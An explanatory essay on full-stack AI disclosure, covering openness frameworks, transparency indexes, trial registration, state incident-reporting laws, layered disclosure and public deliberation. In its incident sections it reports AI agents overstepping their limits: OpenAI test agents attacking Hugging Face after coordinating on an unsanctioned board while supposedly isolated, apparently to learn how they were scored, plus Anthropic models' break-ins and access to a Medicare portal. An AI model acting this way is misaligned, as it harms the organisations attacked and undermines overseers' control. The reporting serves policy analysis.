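Full-stack disclosure has no settled definition. Here it means disclosing every layer of a system, from its training data to incidents after launch. If a hospital publishes only its triage software's error rate, for example, patients have to trust the figure. With full-stack disclosure, the hospital would also publish the data, software and records behind the figure, so anyone with the right skills could check it.

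### Eight layers

A general-purpose model has roughly eight layers that a developer could disclose.

| Layer | What an outsider could check with it | What the outsider has without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether it contained the test questions, or a particular person's posts | Guesses from the model's answers |
| Code | Whether the developer filtered the data and trained the model as it claims | The developer's description |
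| Compute | Whether the model is above a legal threshold | Rough estimates |
| Weights | How one fixed version behaves on any test, without the developer's filters | Answers from a service that may change overnight |
| Intended behaviour | Whether a bad answer broke the developer's rules or followed them | Guesses about what the developer wanted |
| Test results | Whether the same prompts and code produce the same scores | A score that nobody else can repeat |
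| Internal safety decisions | Who approved a release, and on what evidence | The fact that the release happened |
| Deployment and incidents | How often the model causes harm per million uses | The cases that become public |

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he can wait until morning. Someone who sees only that answer can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in the developer's rules for it. If the rules require the model to send such people to hospital, the model is at fault. But the developer's rules may instead direct it to avoid alarming users, in which case the model did what the developer wanted and the rules are at fault.

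Incident reports are hard to interpret without data on use. One public database recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). But if people used AI twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, the number of reported incidents per use fell.

Internal decisions are easier to follow when a company has published its earlier promises. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports a finding by reviewers for the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their safety commitments. An outsider can find such a change by comparing published versions, but would need internal records to learn why the company made it.

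### Grading a release

A company may call its model "open" because anyone can download it, because the licence is permissive, or because the documentation is thorough. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, separate two of these ideas. Completeness is how many of the model's parts the developer releases, and openness is whether the licences let anyone use, change and share them. Their framework sorts 17 components into three classes, with Class I the most complete:

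- Class III (Open Model) requires the model's architecture, final weights, test results and basic documentation.
- Class II (Open Tooling) adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- Class I (Open Science) adds the training data, the code that prepared it, a detailed research paper and copies of the weights from earlier stages of training.

A release must include every required component to qualify for a class, so a developer can't make up for missing code with better documentation. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that eleven of the components also appear in the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

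White and colleagues don't count the research model BLOOM as open because its licence restricts how people may use it. This restriction matters much more to a company that wants to build on BLOOM than to a researcher who only wants to inspect it. The framework has no component for internal safety decisions, deployment or incidents, so a developer could reach Class I while keeping its incident log secret.

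### Grading a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers more of the stack. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects, including incident reports and whistleblower protection.

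Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average final score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Companies earned about half of the available points for use and effects but only 27% of those for resources, because most disclose little about their training data and computing.

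The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. The fall to 41 does not compare like with like, because the researchers wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36, kept only 9, and made several indicators stricter. They also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49.

The actions of particular companies are better evidence of a retreat. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

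A company can score highly even if its model is unsafe, because the index measures only how much the company discloses. The index gives every indicator the same weight, so a company earns one point for naming the firm whose computers it used, which 9 of the 13 did, and the same for disclosing major security incidents. A company with a score of 95 could therefore be withholding the five most important facts.

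### Replication, faults and trust

The main scientific benefit of full disclosure is that other people can repeat the developer's work. Suppose a model scores 65% on a medical test with 200 questions, 60 of which were in its training data. If it got all 60 right, it got only 70 of the other 140 right, so its accuracy on questions it hadn't seen is 50%. Outsiders who have the training data and the test can find this out, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between the two.

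Outsiders also find faults the developer missed. White and colleagues give the example of XZ, a widely used compression tool in which the open-source community discovered malicious code in 2024. If each of 100 researchers has an independent 1% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. But publication doesn't guarantee 100 people will look, and attackers can read the same files.

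The third benefit is that people need to trust the developer less. A hospital could commission its own tests of a model instead of relying on the developer's summary or on an auditor the developer pays. Outsiders still have to trust that the published files are the ones the developer used, and it is especially hard to show that nothing is missing.

### Open weights

A developer that publishes only the weights provides some of these benefits. Researchers can test the model without asking permission and return to the same version next year. Users also depend less on the supplier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has little commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model offline on their phones to diagnose cassava disease. Mozilla campaigns for openness, but these are real advantages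 for people a large company might not serve.

Published weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In the 2025 index, the five developers that published their flagship model's weights scored higher on average than the other eight. But among those five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

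Publishing weights can make another layer less transparent. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count how many people ask about chest pain and check the model's answers for problems. It can't monitor copies that people run themselves, so it has much less to report about use and incidents. It also can't recall the weights if those copies turn out to be dangerous.

### What trial registration changed

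Biomedicine has tried requiring researchers to disclose what they intend to measure before they know the results. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and dozens of other things. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of ten. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can pick one on which the drug appeared to work. Trial registration requires them to name their main outcome in advance on a public website, such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov.

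Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

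Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, the success rate might have looked much the same as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the decline. Every trial from the later period was registered, so they couldn't separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute became more involved in designing its trials. They did find evidence against some other explanations. For example, the later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo.

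Studies of other trials give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This avoids comparing trials from different decades, but researchers who don't register their trials may be less careful in other ways. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones.

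The 8% figure also isn't typical of registered heart trials. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* found positive results in 55% of industry-funded trials and 25% of the others, although it also counted results as positive when a treatment was merely no worse than the alternative.

The evidence moderately supports the view that registration makes selective reporting harder. It supports full-stack disclosure only indirectly, because a registry entry reveals very little. An entry is useful because researchers commit to it before they know the results. An AI developer could likewise announce in advance which safety tests it will run, how many attempts the model will get and what score would delay release. Outsiders could then see whether the developer dropped a test or changed the threshold, even if it never published its code.

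### Three fallacies about data disclosure

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three mistaken assumptions behind laws that require developers to describe their training data. They aren't arguing against transparency, and two of them also worked on the transparency index.

The first mistake, which Shen and colleagues call the specification gap, is to assume that the required information serves the law's purpose. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings learns nothing from a statement that the data "may include copyrighted material". She needs to submit a drawing and get a yes or no, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires this. An auditor who wants to know whether the data represent elderly patients needs a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even that wouldn't settle whether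 the model treats those patients fairly, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training, or introduce bias even when the data are good.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates often compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how American regulators enforce those labels. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling of this kind, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data are harder to check than vitamin content, because a model can retain a text without ever repeating it.

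Even accurate information may change nothing, a problem called the impact gap. Most people won't read a long description of a dataset, and those who do may have no alternative if every good model was trained on the same websites. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of disclosure. After American law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. A developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

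These objections are strong against vague summaries, but not all of them apply to full disclosure. Access to the complete data would close most of the specification gap and make enforcement easier. The impact gap would remain, although the readers who matter most may be journalists, researchers and campaigners who can explain the data to everyone else. Water utilities in Massachusetts improved after they had to mail customers reports of their violations, even though few customers could switch supplier.

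### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. Legislators introduced the bill in January 2024, partly to help consumers make informed choices. Opponents said it threatened trade secrets and used vague terms, and some argued that only high-risk systems should have to disclose their data. Legislators limited the bill to generative AI, replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", and allowed developers to give ranges instead of exact figures. They didn't limit it to high-risk systems, so its requirements don't increase with risk.

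The law had taken effect by the time Shen and colleagues finished their paper in January 2026. OpenAI had posted a short document that mentions public data, synthetic data, and data from partners, users and trainers. Google had posted a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it acknowledged that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's document was the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues concluded that none was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and gives competitors trade secrets that are of little value to consumers.

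Developers have little reason to say more. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under a general unfair competition law. A frank disclosure, by contrast, could help copyright holders sue, and Anthropic has settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

The EU's rule is stricter as written, with a standard template and large fines. But *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published the required summaries. The European Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026, so this only shows what developers did before they could be fined.

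### Secrets, privacy and cost

xAI's complaint about trade secrets has some force. A competitor can use a description of effective training data immediately, while most customers can't use it at all. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose nearly everything on the index's list, but its methods may be worth less to rivals than those of a company with a leading model.

Some checks require less disclosure. A developer could say, when asked, whether particular documents were in its data without releasing the rest. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the dataset before training, then use it later to prove to an inspector that nobody had altered the files. But moving a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, so it can't show whether the developer used a slightly edited copy of the illustrator's work or a newspaper's article.

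Privacy is a separate problem, because disclosure can expose other people's private information. Incident logs may contain users' private conversations. If a model's training data include a woman's posts about her illness, publishing the dataset would spread them further. Removing names helps, but someone who knows her town, age and diagnosis may still recognise her. She has good reason to want to know whether the developer used her posts, but equally good reason to oppose publishing the dataset.

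Documentation takes relatively little work. The index gave companies four to six weeks to complete their reports, and Blankvoort and colleagues, whose research Mozilla supported, found that four of the five EU summaries they reviewed passed, including some from small open-source teams. But a university that received every file for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would still need about the same amount of computing to reproduce it. In practice, it could rerun the tests, examine samples of the data or train a much smaller version.

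### Having the files and understanding them

Nobody can read a model's weights and see what they do, as a programmer can with a line of malicious code. Reading 400 billion weights at one per second would take about 12,700 years, and the reader would still not know how the model handles chest pain. Researchers can run experiments on the weights, but these take time, and the results can often be interpreted in more than one way.

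Complete training data can also mislead an inspector. Shen and colleagues describe research in which language models reproduced a text word for word by piecing it together from fragments, even though the text wasn't in their training data. An inspector who searched the data for an author's paragraph would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the developer hadn't used the author's work in any form.

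Anthropic had full access to its own models and test records but still took more than a month to correct its first account of the break-ins. Outsiders with the same files might have found the mistake sooner, but only if they had the skill and time to run their own experiments.

Some faults are easier to find without a system's code and training data. An auditor can discover from old cases alone that a triage tool ranks elderly patients too low, but she would need the code and data to find out why.

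## Different disclosure for regulators, auditors and the public

The gravest risks need the most scrutiny, but publishing the details may increase them. A hospital can publish almost everything about its triage tool without endangering anyone, but a developer whose model can explain how to make a virus more contagious has a harder choice. Outsiders should be able to check for this ability, but the best evidence of it is the explanation itself, which would also help anyone who wanted to make the virus.

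Layered disclosure gives the public a summary and a few trusted groups the details behind it. The aim is to have the details scrutinized without making them public. A dispute over bird flu research shows how hard this can be to arrange.

### The H5N1 papers

By the end of 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. The virus rarely spread between people, but two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

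The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers. In December 2011, the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals' editors were willing to consider it if scientists with a good reason could still get the missing details.

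Nobody managed to set up that second layer. It would have had to include flu laboratories and health ministries in many countries, and export controls and freedom-of-information law were both obstacles. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because laboratories could then look for the dangerous mutations in wild viruses. Some of the information was already public, since Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

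The board read revised versions in March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's, which now explained more clearly that ferrets infected through the air hadn't died. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, both with all the details, which they had held back for about six months.

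There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the papers. That doesn't show that publication was safe, because attacks with engineered viruses would be very rare in any case. The delay was still sensible, because a journal can't take back what it has printed. It would have been better to settle the question before the experiments, when there was no recipe to protect.

### Who gets what

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into software that thousands of hospitals use. A layered scheme might divide the information like this:

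| Recipient | Information | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A summary of the danger, the tests and the limits on who may use the model | Avoid the product, complain, press for stricter rules |
| Vetted researchers | The tests, and supervised access to the model | Repeat the tests and look for dangers the developer missed |
| Auditors | Unredacted safety documents, internal records and interviews with staff | Check whether the company did what its summary claims |
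| Regulator | Any of this on request, and prompt reports of incidents | Order changes, warn others, impose fines |

The table leaves out the people who need the information most urgently. The company that makes the hospital software has to know the exact flaw to fix it, and the hospitals have to know which machines to disconnect.

The developer writes the public summary, so it can choose what to leave out. The other layers of disclosure are partly a check on this, because an auditor who has read the internal records can tell the public whether the summary is fair. That benefit disappears if auditors are not allowed to speak publicly.

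Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, defend layered disclosure for software that makes decisions about people. They point out that job applicants, the general public and a company's competitors want different information and use it differently, so an all-or-nothing disclosure rule will serve some of them badly. For example, a lender could tell applicants which facts count against them without revealing its code to competitors.

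Restricted information can still leak, however. If 100 vetted researchers each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 1,000 researchers, it is 63%. Restricted access therefore works well for keeping a secret among a few people for a few months, but poorly among many people for decades. The second layer for the H5N1 papers would have had to include many people.

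### When to stop disclosing

A simple rule is to keep disclosing until the next detail would add more risk than accountability. Suppose we could score both on one scale. Telling the public that the model has a dangerous hacking skill might add 10 points of accountability and 1 of risk. Publishing the prompts that make it attack a hospital might add 2 points of accountability and 30 of risk, so public disclosure should exclude the prompts. Giving the same prompts to six government inspectors might add 8 points of accountability, because they could rerun the attack, and only 1 of risk. Applying the rule to each recipient separately leads to layered disclosure.

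Alpay and Alakkad (2025), in *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency*, give a more formal version. It chooses the state of disclosure *x* that makes

risk(*x*) − λ × gain(*x*)

as small as possible, provided that accountability is at least some minimum. Here λ is the weight given to the benefits of openness, such as public trust. The minimum is the most useful part. Without it, a company could justify complete secrecy just by claiming that the risk was large enough.

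The formula also assumes that further disclosure never lowers the risk, a simplification made mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. The H5N1 papers are a counterexample if they helped laboratories notice a dangerous strain early.

Both sides of the rule are hard to measure. The accountability that a detail adds depends on which faults would have gone unnoticed without it, and nobody observes what happens both with and without the detail. The risk depends on who is trying to cause harm, what they already know and what else they are missing. Combining details can also add risk. A program's name and a description of a type of flaw may each be harmless, but an attacker who has both may know where to look. The 12–6 vote on Fouchier's paper shows how much experts can disagree after reading the same manuscript.

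Officials can still use the rule to rank details, even if they can't calculate where to stop disclosing them. Publishing a count of incidents adds hardly any risk, so the count should nearly always be public. Working instructions for an attack should nearly always stay confidential, since they contain little an ordinary voter could use. Most disputes will be about the material in between, such as test methods and accounts of what went wrong.

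### What the three state laws keep confidential

California, New York and Illinois already divide disclosures about frontier models into public and confidential ones. The public disclosures are large developers' safety frameworks and a report on each new model, which includes details such as its intended uses and restrictions, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The confidential disclosures are mainly incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

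| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives ordinary incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
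| First annual report on incidents | January 2027 | From January 2028 | January 2029, in the bill's May 2026 text |

California and New York also define the start of the reporting period differently, and this wording probably matters as much as the number of days. California counts from when a developer "discovers" an incident, but the law doesn't define the word, according to Mondaq. A company might investigate for six weeks before it accepts that it has discovered anything. In New York, the 72 hours can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

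The drawback of a short deadline is that early reports are often wrong, as Anthropic's first account of its models' break-ins was. California and New York both allow amendments, so developers can send a quick warning and correct it later.

The first report can contain very little detail. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticizes all three acts for not specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence a developer must keep. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, a regulator who asks for them on day 40 may have only the plain statement to rely on.

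Members of the public can't use state records laws to obtain these reports in California or New York. They get an annual report with anonymised totals instead, and California Agency Reports lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Anonymity is difficult when so few companies train frontier models. If the report describes two incidents in enough detail to be useful, readers may guess which companies were involved, but if officials remove those details, readers may learn only that two incidents occurred.

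The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which predates the final act, adds an audit and gives auditors the unredacted versions of a company's published documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and it also sends the redacted copy to the state. The company's own auditor would therefore normally see more than the regulator. The company must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, but the regulator can't easily judge that explanation without seeing the redacted text.

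### Carnegie's advice on implementation

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should implement SB 53. It starts from a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma, which SB 53 is meant to ease by producing evidence early. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and the government checks their claims.

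Confidential reports help catch offenders and also provide evidence for the next law. The Carnegie report says California will have to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it treats triage of that information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years.

Triage becomes more important if the state widens its definition of an incident. Suppose a wider definition brings in 1,000 reports a year, of which 10 describe something serious, and the office can investigate 50. If the office picks 50 at random, it will find one serious case every two years on average. If it first reads all the reports quickly and ranks nine of the ten serious ones in the top 50, it will find nine a year. Asking companies for more reports without hiring people to sort them would mostly add to the number that go uninvestigated.

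### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Two incidents from 2026 show which rules would speed up disclosure. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly within days.

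California's 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 4 August, so OpenAI told the public about the incident before even a confidential report would have been due. It isn't clear that the law required a report. As with Anthropic's break-ins, there were no known injuries, so the duty to report would depend largely on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, published fuller reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. A company could not have put much of this in a 72-hour notice. Other platforms learned from the early warning that they should check their systems, and outsiders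 could later use the full reports to judge what had gone wrong.

Reporting was slower in the second case, which involved access in June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government received a report in September, at least two months later. How much a reporting rule could have shortened that gap depends on when the developer learned of the access.

| Possible rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
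|---|---|---|
| Report within 72 hours instead of 15 days | Little difference | Helps only if the developer already knew and the access counted as an incident |
| Count unauthorised access even if nobody is hurt | A clear duty to report, but no earlier publicity | A report to an American state, which might not pass it on |
| Monitor models during training and testing | Might have caught the attack while it was happening | Might have brought the discovery closer to June |
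| Tell the affected organisation directly | Little difference, because Hugging Face had noticed | The government hears soon after the developer does |

The last two rules together would have helped Australia most. A deadline starts only when somebody discovers the problem, and the discovery doesn't help the victim if an office in Sacramento receives the report and doesn't pass it on. California's law lets officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or the organisation whose systems a model has entered. New York's law is broader and allows reports to go to "other governmental entities", but it leaves the choice to the office.

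Other American laws wouldn't reliably fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no broad US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide it matters to investors, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly traded in July. All 50 states have laws on breaches of personal data, but these mostly put the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

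OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wants the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed wider incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. These are recommendations, and the summary includes no commitment to tell victims.

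### Secrecy that protects the company

A company can call information dangerous to disclose when it is only embarrassing. Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials and courts shouldn't accept such claims at face value, because the people who run a system may use secrecy to hide bias or poor work. They would start with figures that reveal no trade secrets, such as error rates for different groups. If a triage tool ranked 4% of elderly patients too low but only 1% of everyone else, the burden would be on the hospital, which has the information, to explain the difference or disclose more.

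The same test is harder to apply to frontier models, because no one can measure an error rate for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A regulator can still ask to see the unredacted file and decide whether the danger is real, but someone has to know the file exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

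Whistleblowers are a less dependable source of information than supporters of California's AI law hoped. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an accountant who came across a hidden incident report might not qualify.

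### Regulators who are too close to the industry

Confidential reporting also depends on the regulator acting on what it reads. If it doesn't, the public can't tell, just as patients couldn't tell whether the first hospital's secret inspector was diligent or lazy. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, makes a similar objection to a federal plan for reviewing models before release. She argues that a review the companies help design isn't independent, and that most of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

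The Carnegie report shows how closely connected people in this field are. One of its authors now works at Anthropic and another at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. A member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. None of this shows that anybody acted improperly, and the state needs staff who understand the technology, but these connections are a good reason not to let a single office be the only reader of the incident reports.

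Illinois sends incident reports to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency, so either office can notice if the other does nothing. A regulator could also publish facts about its own work that wouldn't help attackers, such as how many reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how often it demanded changes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that argument applies to the regulator's record too.

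### Obscurity and delay

Security engineers have distrusted secrecy since at least 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. An attacker may find a secret flaw independently, and people who might have repaired it don't know it exists. A developer's safeguards are weak if they work only as long as nobody discovers how to bypass them.

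The objection is strongest when someone can fix the problem. Security researchers who find a software flaw commonly tell its maker in private, then publish after a set period, often 90 days, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. This gives the maker time to fix it but doesn't let the maker delay publication by staying silent. If a model discovers the flaw in the hospitals' software, the model's developer could follow the same practice.

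A state could similarly publish each incident report after a year unless the regulator gave a written reason to wait, and that reason would expire after another year. Companies that knew their reports would eventually be published might write vaguer ones, so the state would also have to require them to keep their logs and let investigators compare the logs with the reports.

Delaying publication for a fixed period doesn't work for a virus recipe, because a virus can't be patched and the recipe will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. The regulator could keep the recipe confidential indefinitely and still publish that it exists, which company's model produced it, who has checked it and when the decision to withhold it will next be reviewed.

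## Public deliberation in biomedicine

A virologist can estimate how much a recipe for a dangerous virus would help an attacker, but she has no special authority on how much danger the public should accept so that laboratories can look for the same virus in wild birds. Public deliberation puts such questions to ordinary people, who learn about the issue, hear opposing views, discuss it and give reasoned recommendations. A citizens' jury, developed by the Jefferson Center in the United States in the 1970s, typically brings together a couple of dozen people over several days. A citizens' assembly is a larger version.

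Polls, consultations, expert panels and citizens' juries provide different information. If a hospital were considering software that ranks its emergency patients, a poll of 1,000 residents would show what people think now, although most of them have never thought about it. A consultation open to anyone would mainly attract people with strong opinions or something to gain or lose. Experts could estimate how many patients the software would rank too low. A citizens' jury would hear from the experts, nurses and patients' groups, then say whether that number is acceptable and on what conditions, but its verdict wouldn't show how many residents agree.

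### The argument for deliberation

The case for asking a jury rests on three claims:

1. How much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement.
2. The people who bear a risk have standing to judge it.
3. Discussing the evidence improves people's judgement.

If all three are true, officials who face a high-stakes decision should ask some of the people at risk to deliberate and take their answer seriously.

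Decisions about biomedical risk depend partly on values. Suppose a treatment would spare 95 of 100 children a fatal disease but give the other 5 a milder one. Doctors can measure these rates, but they can't measure whether parents may accept that gamble for a child. How many children would get the milder disease is a factual question, though, and a citizens' jury that voted on it would be guessing. The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice, because scientists make a value judgement when they decide how much evidence of safety is enough.

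People who bear a risk have standing to be heard in decisions about it. A decision about emergency patients, for example, would be hard to defend if no patient had any say in it. But the people at risk can't always attend. A heritable edit, which doctors can't practically reverse, puts the risk on children who don't exist yet. Their future parents can speak for them, but those parents also stand to gain a healthy child who is genetically theirs. The standing of people at risk also doesn't justify giving a jury a veto, because nobody elected the jurors and a decision about fertility treatment, for instance, also affects taxpayers and disabled people.

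The claim about better judgement is the hardest to test. Researchers can check whether jurors learned facts, but they have no agreed right answer to compare the jurors' conclusions with. Discussion can also make people's views worse. In 2005, Sunstein and two colleagues asked small groups in one liberal and one conservative Colorado town to discuss subjects such as climate change. Most groups' opinions became more extreme and less varied. Those groups were like-minded and heard no witnesses, while a well-run jury has mixed members, speakers on several sides and a facilitator, so the result is more a reason to design juries carefully than to reject them.

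Researchers have begun to assess that design more systematically. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* presents an evaluation tool and applies it to a 2023 Australian jury on when health services should use AI to detect disease. A good result on such a tool can show that the organisers ran a jury carefully, but not that the jury reached the right conclusion.

### Mitochondrial donation

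Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause incurable and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors take the nuclear DNA, which contains the vast majority of a person's genes, from the mother's egg or embryo. They put it into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and whose nuclear DNA has been removed. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

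In *Mitochondria replacement*, the health minister Anna Soubry (2013) explained that British law prohibited the technique as a treatment, but that Parliament had created a power in 2008 to permit it by regulation. In January 2012, ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research, to find out what the public thought. *Mitochondria replacement consultation*, the HFEA's advice to the government, describes the request.

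The HFEA used several methods at once, so the project also shows how differently the methods work. The figures come from *Public dialogue* (Humphris-Bach, 2015) and *Evaluation of the project* (Watermeyer and Rowe, 2013).

| Method | Who took part | What they did | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative workshops | About 30 people in each of three cities | Met twice to learn about the techniques and discuss them | In favour |
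| Survey | 979 people, chosen by quota to resemble the public | Answered an interviewer's questions | Over half very or fairly positive |
| Open meetings | 53 people in London and 39 in Manchester | Heard a panel of speakers and debated | At one meeting, many felt an ethical duty to offer the techniques |
| Open questionnaire | 1,836 people and organisations that chose to reply | Read information online and answered seven questions | Slightly more against than for |
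| Patient focus group | Six or seven people affected by mitochondrial disease | Discussed it in depth | Families should have the choice |

Watermeyer and Rowe, whom the funders hired to evaluate the project, attribute the negative questionnaire results mainly to the format. They argue that people filling in a form tend to react quickly, while people in a workshop can ask questions and work through the problem together. But survey respondents also reacted quickly, and most were positive. A better explanation is that the questionnaire was the only large exercise whose respondents selected themselves. Many opponents objected to any interference with the natural or spiritual side of reproduction, or to any manipulation of embryos, and a second workshop on safety wouldn't have answered either objection.

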